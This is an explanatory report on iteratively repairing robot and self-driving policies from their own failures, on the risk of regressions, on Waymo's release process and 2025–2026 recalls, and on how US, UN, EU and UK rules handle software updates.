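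Software can enforce these limits. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (2019) describes a system that counts how often engineers use a test set and alerts them to replace it at a preset limit. Engineers can then use the old set for development. An algorithm in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) compares results on the training data and a hidden set, and reveals information about the hidden set only when they differ by more than a noisy threshold. It also stops once a fixed budget is used up. Under these limits, engineers learn little about why an update failed, so they need a separate set for diagnosis.

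The formulas cover the worst case, in which engineers deliberately exploit the test set. Results with image classifiers have been much better. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that when researchers built new test sets for two heavily used benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, scores fell but newer models still did better than older ones. The researchers found little or no overfitting from repeated use of the original test sets. This is less reassuring for driving repairs, because engineers often train the policy on the same scenarios it failed.

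### Three systems that learn from their own failures

Three systems from autumn 2026 repair robot policies in rounds, without a person demonstrating each correction.

In *AeroRSI*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2026) train a 2-billion-parameter policy that flies a simulated drone to a target described in words. In each round, the policy flies 7,611 training routes. The software then restores the simulator to states 1 to 16 actions before a failure and tries up to seven alternative actions, four from the policy and three from simple rules, such as climbing over an obstacle. After each alternative, the current policy flies on for 8 to 20 actions. An action becomes a corrective target only if the policy gets through this stretch, or lands successfully, in two separate flights.

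Corrections receive 80% of the weight in training. The other 20% goes to states from successful flights, where the target is the current policy's own action. From the second round on, 30% of the corrections come from the previous round.

*RoboCoEvo* (Qi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language-model agent to repair policies for simulated household and tabletop robots. The agent groups similar failures, then writes one program to detect each group and another to recover from it. It runs the recovery program from the failed states and from slightly altered copies of them, and keeps the successful runs as corrections. Half of the training examples come from the original demonstrations and half from the corrections collected in all rounds so far.

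In *Skill-Space Shooting for Autonomous Robot Policy Improvement*, Rui, Wang and colleagues (2026) start with people teaching a physical robot a library of short skills, such as grasping an object or opening a drawer. When a detector predicts that the policy will fail, a vision-language model selects a skill, which controls the robot until the model judges the problem solved. The policy then resumes. The policy is later trained on the initial demonstrations, earlier corrections and, from the new runs, only the accepted skill segments of completed tasks. The skills stay fixed throughout.

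| System | Test | Success before | Success after | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AeroRSI | 3,005 simulated drone routes | 46.4% | 67.5% | 3 |
| RoboCoEvo | 50 two-armed tabletop tasks (RoboTwin) | 79% | 93% | 2 |
| RoboCoEvo | 10 kitchen tasks (RoboCasa) | 79% | 91% | 2 |
| RoboCoEvo | 6 long household tasks (BEHAVIOR-1K) | 23% | 34% | 2 |
| Skill-Space Shooting | Putting tape in a drawer, physical robot | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 4 |

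The policies run alone in these tests, without the agent or the skill library. AeroRSI also halved the collision rate, from 38.6% to 19.1%.

The controls suggest that the quality of the corrections matters more than the amount of data. When Wu and colleagues trained the drone on an obstacle-avoidance rule without checking the rule's actions, success fell to 39.8%. With randomly chosen rule-based actions, success was 49.2% without checking and 61.6% when they checked that the policy could complete the flight after each action.

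Qi and colleagues ran a similar comparison on one household task, picking up rubbish, with 40 attempts per policy. The original policy succeeded 17 times, compared with 14 after training on more successful demonstrations and 23 after training on RoboCoEvo's corrections. When the agent wrote a separate recovery for every failure, a policy trained on these recoveries succeeded 8 times. The researchers attribute this to inconsistent training data, since the agent solved similar problems in different ways.

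The evidence for Skill-Space Shooting is weaker because each method had one training run and each test had 20 or 30 attempts. Its policy stacked cubes in 25 of 30 attempts, compared with 24 for a policy trained on an equal duration of extra human demonstrations. When preparing coffee, its policy completed 71% of the steps on average, compared with 46% for the other policy. Rui and colleagues report the best of each policy's last three tests, which tends to raise the scores. If a policy's true success rate stayed at 60%, the best of three tests with 20 attempts each would average about 69%. Both policies were scored this way, so it affects the reported scores more than the comparison between them.

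### Whether old corrections fade

AeroRSI's early corrections lasted through all three rounds. At the failure points from the first round, a newly sampled action worked 33% of the time with the original policy, 63% after one round and 74% after three. Replay contributed little, as the second round ended at 66.0% with it and 65.7% without it, a difference well within the noise. Training without the examples of current behaviour left the first-round success rate almost unchanged but raised the collision rate from 29.5% to 32.0%, because the drone turned more often than necessary.

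The paper's test statistics imply that the final policy completed about 900 routes that the original had failed, but failed about 270 that the original had completed, almost a fifth of the original's successes. The simulation is not deterministic, however, and flying the same policy twice changes the result on about a quarter of all routes. Many of the 270 losses may therefore be due to chance, and only repeated flights on each route could identify the real ones.

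Three rounds are also too few to show what would happen after 52. AeroRSI replays only the previous round's corrections, so the third round does not train on those from the first. RoboCoEvo keeps the corrections from every round, but together they make up only half of the training examples. After 52 rounds of equal size, each round's corrections would be about 1% of the training examples. Qi and colleagues did not compare the equal split with other ratios, so its effect on the results is unknown.

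RoboCoEvo's progress was also less even than its averages suggest. In the first round, 14 of the 98 types of failure in the RoboTwin tests and 19 of the 48 in RoboCasa did not become less common. On one household task, setting mousetraps, the policy succeeded 8 times out of 40 at the start, 10 after the first round and 7 after the second, although the average over all six tasks rose in both rounds. The fall from 10 to 7 could easily be chance. The order effects in ContinualDrive suggest that the last failures a policy trains on may also influence its final score.

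### New failures and outdated detectors

Each repair exposes failures later in the task. In a RoboCoEvo test that involved canning meat, the original robot failed to get the jar out of the cabinet in 51% of attempts. After two rounds of repair, this fell to 3%, and the robot reached the sausage in 79% of attempts, but it still never completed the task. In AeroRSI, the share of flights that ran out of time rose from 1.2% to 6.8% as collisions fell.

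Collecting new data in every round is worthwhile because new failures appear. Wu and colleagues reached 66.0% success with two full rounds. Success was 60.3% when they instead trained a second time on the first round's corrections, and 63.0% when they collected twice as many failures from the original policy and trained once. The third round added only 1.5 points, which could be noise.

The software that identifies failures also goes out of date. RoboCoEvo's first detectors assigned at least 94% of the original policies' failures to the right type, but only 54% to 72% after the policies were updated once. Revising the detectors brought the figure back to at least 93%. Skill-Space Shooting keeps its detector fixed, which saves work but risks the same decline. A fleet operator who revises the detectors would have to repeat that work with every update.

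AeroRSI uses almost all of its computing to find and check corrections. A round takes about 100 GPU-hours, of which training takes less than half an hour. RoboCoEvo used 36 GPU-hours to produce the corrections for the rubbish task, and the agent processed 261 million tokens (units of text).

### A rule for promoting a new version

*BetaMem* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a criterion for deciding when a new version of a robot's memory rules should replace the active one. It updates the rules for storing, finding and discarding records of what the robot has seen, while the model weights and motor control stay fixed.

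After a failure, a language model identifies the memory rule that probably caused it and proposes candidate changes to that rule alone. The software replays the same held-out observations and questions with the active version and each candidate. A candidate qualifies if it improves on the target type of failure by a preset margin, stays within its storage and computing limits, and adds no more than a preset number of unsupported changes to memory. The best candidate then goes through a staged trial, and the system keeps the previous version for rollback.

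Setting the margins before generating candidates prevents engineers from choosing a threshold that favours a candidate they already prefer. But the rule compares each candidate only with the active version, so permitted increases in unsupported changes can add up over many promotions. The held-out set also becomes a less reliable test if the system keeps reusing it. The paper's experiments test the memory system but not the promotion rule.

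The old and new memory rules can be run on the same recorded observations, because changing the rules does not alter what the robot saw. Driving policies would need a closed-loop comparison, because a policy's actions affect what the car sees next. Rolling back is simpler, since restoring the old weights restores the old policy exactly, including the failure that prompted the repair. An operator would still need a staged release on roads to find problems before the whole fleet has the update.

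### What carries over to road vehicles

The lessons about method are the most likely to carry over to driving, because they agree with results there. R²LPL also improved by collecting new failures in every round, and Zhong and colleagues also found that a rule-based expert can suggest actions that do not prevent the crash. The size of the gains is a poor guide for deployed cars, which should fail far less often than the robot policies did at the start. About 55% of AeroRSI's training flights failed before the first round, producing more than 4,000 failures. A driving policy that failed once in 10,000 trips would need about 42 million trips to produce that many.

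AeroRSI also depends on restoring the exact state before a failure. Its first round tested 15,237 continuations from such states. Engineers could do this for a road crash only in a reconstruction, where a correction might pass both checks just because of how the simulated drivers react.

Physical robots can often try again after a mistake, but a car about to hit a pedestrian cannot. Skill-Space Shooting allows up to three retries, and a skill repaired 70% to 77% of the failures that the detector correctly flagged. Rui and colleagues calculate that three independent attempts would succeed at least 97% of the time. Retries are unlikely to be independent, however, because a skill that cannot handle a situation may fail every time.

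A car cannot use some of the drone's solutions. Over three rounds, the drone learned to fly over obstacles, and its median peak height rose from 10 to 36 metres. With a height limit of 15 metres, it kept about four-fifths of its improvement. The gain was 27 points on test routes in familiar environments, but only 9 in unfamiliar ones. An operator that repairs its policy in one city should therefore test the repaired policy separately in each new city.

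None of these experiments ran for more than six rounds, so they cannot show whether small losses would accumulate over a year of weekly updates. Researchers could find out in simulation by running 52 rounds and comparing each version with its predecessor and the original version on hidden scenarios. If each round used as much compute as AeroRSI's currently do, the rounds alone would take about 5,200 GPU-hours, or roughly $10,000 at $2 an hour.

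## Releasing a fix to a robotaxi fleet, and what happened afterwards

A robotaxi operator can install an update on thousands of vehicles within days, so a mistake can spread just as quickly. Operators therefore release new versions in steps and keep monitoring them afterwards. In Waymo's recalls since 2025, one update introduced a new failure, and similar failures continued after two of the repairs.

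### From a finished update to the whole fleet

Engineers first run the update and the deployed checkpoint on the same stored scenarios. These regression tests can expose a dangerous error without putting anyone at risk, but only if the test set contains the relevant scenario and the simulator reproduces it accurately.

The next step is to run the update on working vehicles in shadow mode. The update receives live sensor data and plans a path, but the deployed version keeps control. Shadow mode tests the update on real images and the real mix of traffic, and shows whether it runs fast enough on the vehicle's computer. It is still an open-loop test, so if the update would have changed lanes, engineers can't learn from it how the car behind would have reacted.

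Shadow mode also produces many disagreements to review. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and the operator runs an update in shadow mode on 1% of it. Those cars drive about 40,000 miles a week, which is about 290,000 stretches of 20 seconds. If the two versions disagree in 1% of those stretches, engineers have about 2,900 disagreements a week to sort into improvements, regressions and harmless differences.

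A limited rollout puts the update on a small part of the fleet. It gives the first evidence of how other road users, passengers and remote staff respond to the update, but rare failures may not appear. Waymo linked 12 police citations over about seven weeks to one failure at school buses. If a version with that failure ran on 5% of the fleet for two weeks, the chance of at least one citation would be about 16%.

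The operator continues monitoring after the whole fleet has the update, when the cars finally drive enough miles for rare failures to appear. If a serious failure appears, the operator can roll back to the previous version, but this also brings back the failures that the update had fixed.

### Waymo's criteria for approving a release

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo decides whether to release a new version. The company reviews each version against twelve criteria, including cybersecurity, collision risk, traffic rules and behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists. The specialist responsible for each method writes a report, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides.

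The board also decides how to release the version. It can exclude some driving conditions, cap the fleet's mileage, divide that mileage among cities and set a timetable for the rollout. Extra monitoring early in the rollout shows whether the vehicles perform as expected from the tests. After that, a Field Safety programme monitors for new risks and can suspend all or part of the service.

Several criteria could detect a regression, but none of them requires Waymo to count the scenarios that the deployed version passed and the new one fails. The collision-avoidance tests compare the driving system with a model of an attentive human driver and grade scenarios in groups. Suppose the human model avoids a crash in 80 of 100 scenarios, the deployed version in 95 and the new version in 90. The new version still avoids ten more crashes than the human model, even though it crashes in at least five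 scenarios where the deployed version did not.

Another criterion compares a release's predicted collision rate with that of earlier releases, but it would miss a regression that makes the car break a traffic law without crashing. The criterion for traffic rules could catch this, because it sets minimum scores for groups of scenarios and targets for events per mile or per encounter. Waymo also compares releases on other performance measures, but uses that comparison only as additional information.

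Favarò and colleagues give no numerical targets, so outsiders can't tell how large a decline Waymo would accept. They write that no single criterion overrides the others, although single events have blocked releases or restricted active ones. Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how companies should show that a vehicle is ready.

### The update that made cars drive past school buses

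American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop sign on an arm while children get on or off. Texas law requires other drivers to stop and wait. In autumn 2025, some Waymo vehicles stopped for a bus but drove on too early.

Waymo's explanation is in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Waymo's driving system already had features to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the system sometimes treated its waiting car as blocking the bus and moved it out of the way.

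According to the filing, the behaviour appeared only with the August release, which makes this a clear public example of a regression caused by an update. It can't be confirmed as catastrophic forgetting, because the filing doesn't specify whether Waymo retrained a network or changed ordinary code. The failure came from combining an old feature for giving way with new predictions. A test of prediction accuracy alone might have shown an improvement.

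Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September, and its field monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. Waymo decided on 30 October to issue a fix outside its normal release schedule. It validated the fix, then installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known event.

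A rollback to the version before August should have removed this behaviour sooner, but would also have undone the release's other changes. The filing doesn't say whether Waymo considered one.

On 17 October, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo vehicle in Georgia drove around a stopped bus near children getting off. Waymo's fleet was then driving about 2 million miles a week, and NHTSA judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened. Topka, the head of the agency's defects office, later asked Waymo whether it had developed a fix and planned to file a recall for it.

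Waymo filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 driving systems, all of which already had the new software. The company knew of no collisions related to the behaviour. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, claimed in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) that the November updates had made the vehicles better than human drivers in this area. His statement did not include a violation rate for the vehicles or for human drivers.

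### Violations after the fix

The Austin school district had cameras on its buses and kept its own count of violations. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the district listed 19 in a November letter, at least five of which occurred after Waymo had told it that a fix was in place. Some of these later violations may have involved vehicles that had not yet received the update, because the rollout took 12 days.

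Waymo attributed 12 citations to the cause described in the recall, the last on 14 November. If each citation corresponds to one violation, at least seven of Austin's 19 violations had another cause or one that Waymo had not established.

Violations continued after the rollout ended. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses* reports that Austin had issued its 20th citation by 1 December. Education Week (2026) reports that by 23 January 2026, the Austin school district had documented 23 incidents and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles, had opened its own investigation. Districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo not to offer rides while children were travelling to and from school.

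The failure seems to have become less common in Austin, but it did not disappear. The district recorded about 1.5 violations a week up to 20 November, then only four more in the next nine weeks. If three of those weeks were holidays, the old rate would have produced about nine violations. The chance of four or fewer at that rate is about 5%, assuming that the violations were independent.

### A wrong answer from a remote worker

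One of the later violations shows why engineers have to find the cause before retraining. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle in Austin stopped for a school bus on the opposite side of an undivided road. The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out. The car then sent a remote assistance worker a message asking whether this was a school bus with active signals.

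NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the worker, who was in Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended. No crash occurred. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

The car was right to stop at first, so training the policy to stop for buses would not address the worker's wrong answer. Waymo could give the worker a clearer view, require a second opinion, or prevent an answer from overriding the car's detection of flashing lights. The last option would help only if the car detected the lights reliably, and its query to the worker suggests that its confidence was low.

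A simulation that assumes remote workers always answer correctly would have counted this encounter as a pass. Tests of the whole service therefore need to include human error. If remote workers answer 1 in 200 such questions wrongly and the cars send 1,000 of them, about five answers will be wrong, however well the policy drives.

The incident also shows why "better than human drivers" can be a weak standard. Besides the robotaxi, five ordinary passenger vehicles passed the bus while it was stopped. A driving system could break the law less often than these drivers and still endanger children.

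### Whether the school-bus fix was adequate

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to find out whether the fix had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as finding that most incidents happened after the remedy date. NHTSA will also look for the causes of these later incidents.

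Waymo replied that it had significantly improved how its vehicles behave around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

A fix can reduce the rate of violations even if most of them come after it. The August release was in use for about 13 weeks before Waymo finished installing the fix, and about 36 school weeks then passed before NHTSA opened its query. If weekly mileage had stayed the same, the weekly rate of violations could have fallen by more than 60% and most would still have come after the fix. If mileage had doubled, the rate per mile could have fallen by about 80% with the same result.

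This calculation shows only that NHTSA's count is compatible with a large improvement. A better measure would be violations per encounter with a stopped bus, before and after the fix. Greater public attention may also have led to more reports, which would make the later period look worse.

Waymo has received no citations since March, a period that includes about 20 school weeks. By the rule of three, that would put the underlying rate below about 0.15 a week, a tenth of Austin's earlier rate of violations. But citations depend on cameras and police decisions, and the number could also have fallen because the cars met fewer school buses. NHTSA can use its recall query to settle whether the fix worked if it obtains the number of encounters and the cause of each violation.

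NHTSA is separately investigating a Waymo vehicle that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries. The agency is examining whether the car was cautious enough for a school area at drop-off time, not whether the school-bus fix worked.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's freeway failures began in Phoenix in April 2026, when one vehicle on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs closing a ramp and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the fleet received information about closures. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, a passenger said the car sped up among the construction signs and police chased it.

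Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on a recall in June. The amended filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covers 3,871 driving systems. It attributes the failure to the vehicles sometimes not recognising construction zones and sometimes giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

The new software improved recognition, gave construction zones more weight and slowed the car when it detected that it might be inside one. Waymo also made it easier for remote workers to help a car that had entered a zone. It installed the software between 16 and 29 June and began resuming freeway driving on 25 June.

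Giving construction zones more weight could cause regressions. A car that avoids coned lanes more strongly might brake more sharply for stopped traffic, or be slower to enter a coned lane when it is the only escape from a crash. Testing only construction zones would miss these regressions. The school-bus fix has a similar trade-off, because a car that waits more reliably for a bus might stay in the way of a fire engine. Neither recall filing reports results for these cases.

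Closed-lane incidents continued in the autumn. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo narrowed the operating domain to reduce the vehicles' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three more vehicles entered lanes marked closed by cones.

This kind of limit works only if the operator knows where lanes are closed. The operator can block planned closures on its map, but roadworks may start early, move or be missing from the data, and then the policy still has to recognise the cones.

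California banned Waymo from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the state cited repeated entries into construction zones. On 6 November, a Waymo vehicle had also tried to get around highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* reports that Waymo planned to continue testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel.

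On 19 November, Waymo filed recall 26E086 over closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the affected fleet at 4,488 vehicles. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from 11 incidents. As of 30 November, it was still keeping the vehicles off freeways and had no final remedy.

### Incomplete repair or lost skill

The autumn incidents show that the June repair was incomplete for the fleet as a whole, but they don't show that the policy lost its ability to handle construction zones. The repair may never have covered the kinds of closure that the vehicles encountered in October, or a later release may have broken something that worked in June. Some of the vehicles may also not have been part of the June recall, which covered only Waymo's fifth-generation system, while the November recall covered the sixth as well.

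Engineers could separate the first two explanations by reconstructing the autumn scenes and running both the June and October software on them:

| June software | October software | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | The June repair did not cover this case |
| Passes | Fails | A later update caused a regression |
| Passes | Passes | The reconstruction or the recorded conditions may be wrong |

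Even the second result would not prove forgetting in a neural network, because a change to maps, sensor processing or hand-written rules could have the same effect. The engineers would have to swap one component at a time, including the learned policy, before they could attribute the result to the network's weights.

The incident counts can't measure how much the June repair helped. The totals look similar, with 13 incidents over 38 days in the spring and 11 over 40 days in the autumn. If the fleet drove twice as many freeway miles in the autumn, the rate per mile would have fallen by about 60%. But Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, so the vehicles may have met few closures then. Incidents per closure approached would be a better comparison.

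The incidents are also not independent. Seven vehicles made the same mistake in one area on 18 May, which shows how quickly a single error can be repeated across a fleet. Cars that run the same software are likely to fail in the same way at the same place, so these seven failures may be little better than one as evidence of how common the problem is.

### Flooded roads and police hand signals

Two other recalls show that an operator can reduce a danger faster when it can predict where the danger will appear. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle's sensors detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, but the driving system responded wrongly, slowing the vehicle and then driving it into the water.

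According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo responded that same day by using weather controls and map changes to keep its vehicles away from faster roads that might flood. It filed the recall on 6 May while it was still developing a final fix. The restriction reduced the risk immediately, but the vehicles could still make the same faulty decision in any flood the controls failed to predict.

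Police officers directing traffic are harder to avoid in this way, because they can appear at almost any junction. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes a crash on 8 May 2026. An officer signalled a Waymo vehicle to stop, and it did, but passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

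A driving system has to remember the officer's instruction while it can't see the officer. A test that starts when the junction looks clear would leave out the instruction, which is the reason the car shouldn't move off. The test therefore has to start before the officer signals and continue for as long as the officer is out of sight.

Waymo finished updating the fleet for this problem on 6 November, six months after the crash, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. It filed the recall on 19 November, the same day as its recall for closed lanes.

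| Recall | Vehicles or driving systems | First measure | Software fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, 25E084 | 3,067 | Software update | Installed by 17 November 2025; under investigation |
| Flooded roads, 26E026 | 3,791 | Narrower operating domain on the day of the event | In development when filed in May 2026 |
| Freeway construction, 26E035 | 3,871 | Freeway restrictions | Installed by 29 June 2026; similar incidents later |
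| Closed freeway lanes, 26E086 | 4,488 | Narrower operating domain, then no freeway driving | None by 30 November 2026 |
| Police hand signals, 26E087 | 4,488 | Software updates from mid-September | Installed by 6 November 2026 |

These records help trace a failure and its repair, but they reveal little about machine learning. The "cause" field is empty in the filings for school buses, flooded roads and the June freeway recall. The filings describe what the vehicles did and, where there was a fix, what it was supposed to change, but not whether Waymo retrained a network, adjusted its weights directly or wrote a new rule. The recalls therefore can't show how well any of the training methods described earlier works in a fleet.

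### What US law requires

No US federal agency approves a driving-system update before its release. Manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and those standards include no general test of how well an automated system drives. If a manufacturer finds a safety defect, it must notify NHTSA and provide a remedy.

A company can therefore repair its fleet first and file the recall later, as Waymo did with its school bus fix. An earlier recall, 25E034 from May 2025, covered software that Waymo had used until November 2024. NHTSA recorded that all the affected vehicles already had the updated software. Early repair is good for safety, but the public may learn of a defect only after the company has decided how to fix it.

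The recall form includes a question about how the new software differs from the old. After Waymo filed the flooded-road recall without a final fix, NHTSA told the company to submit an amended report describing the remedy. Waymo must therefore explain the repair, but it does not have to report which earlier skills it tested or how many scenarios got worse.

NHTSA can still investigate a fix after its release, as it is doing with Waymo's school-bus fix, but it opened that query almost a year after Waymo finished installing the fix. A state can act faster through its own permits. California restricted Waymo's freeway driving two days after the last three closed-lane incidents. Its conditions for lifting the restriction also focus on the failure, not on other skills the fix might damage.

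### UN, EU and UK rules

UN Regulation No. 156, which applies in the EU and several other markets but not in the United States, requires manufacturers to have an approved system for managing software updates. For each update, the manufacturer must record its purpose, the vehicle functions it may affect, and whether it changes anything covered by the vehicle's approval. The manufacturer must also confirm that the update has passed verification and validation.

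If an installation fails, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous software or enter a safe state. This protects against an interrupted download, but not against an update that installs correctly and then causes the vehicle to drive past stopped school buses.

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping on motorway-type roads, with a driver available to take over, so it does not cover robotaxis. UN guidelines from 2024 were meant to inform wider rules for automated driving systems. They combine audits of a developer's safety management with simulation, track tests, road tests and monitoring of vehicles in service.

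EU Regulation 2022/1426 requires an authority to assess a manufacturer's safety management and test evidence before approving a fully automated vehicle, and requires the manufacturer to report on safety in service. Under the EU's general approval law, the manufacturer must also tell the authority about changes to the approved design, and the authority decides whether a change needs new tests or a new approval. This lets the authority ask for regression results before release, which NHTSA's recall process does not.

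Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. An authorised company must ensure that its vehicles continue to meet the legal test for self-driving, including after updates. The government plans to bring the full system into force in 2027, so there is little experience of how it will assess a retrained policy.

### Whether any rule protects old skills

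None of these rules expressly requires an operator to show that an updated policy still passes every scenario the deployed version passed. The UN rule on software updates comes closest, because it requires the manufacturer to identify affected functions and validate the update. But for a neural network, "affected functions" could mean all of its driving, and a new version could pass validation against fixed safety targets even if some earlier skills had declined.

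The British standard has the same gap. If a deployed version is much safer than a careful human driver, an update can make it less safe and still leave it above the legal minimum.

A regulator could ask the operator to compare the repaired version with the deployed one on the same representative set of scenarios. The operator would report the repairs and regressions, explain every severe regression and give an upper limit on the regression rate. It would also have to state which scenarios it had used for training, and the set would have to include hidden scenarios so that the operator could not train for the test.

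Such a rule could delay an urgent fix. Waymo received the 12 school-bus citations over seven weeks, so at that rate each extra week of testing would have meant one or two more. But a less carefully tested fix could have caused a worse failure elsewhere. An operator can ease this conflict by narrowing the operating domain while it tests the repair, for example by keeping cars off the road at school pick-up times. The regulator could then require evidence that the repair corrects the failure and preserves the earlier skills before the operator lifts the restriction.
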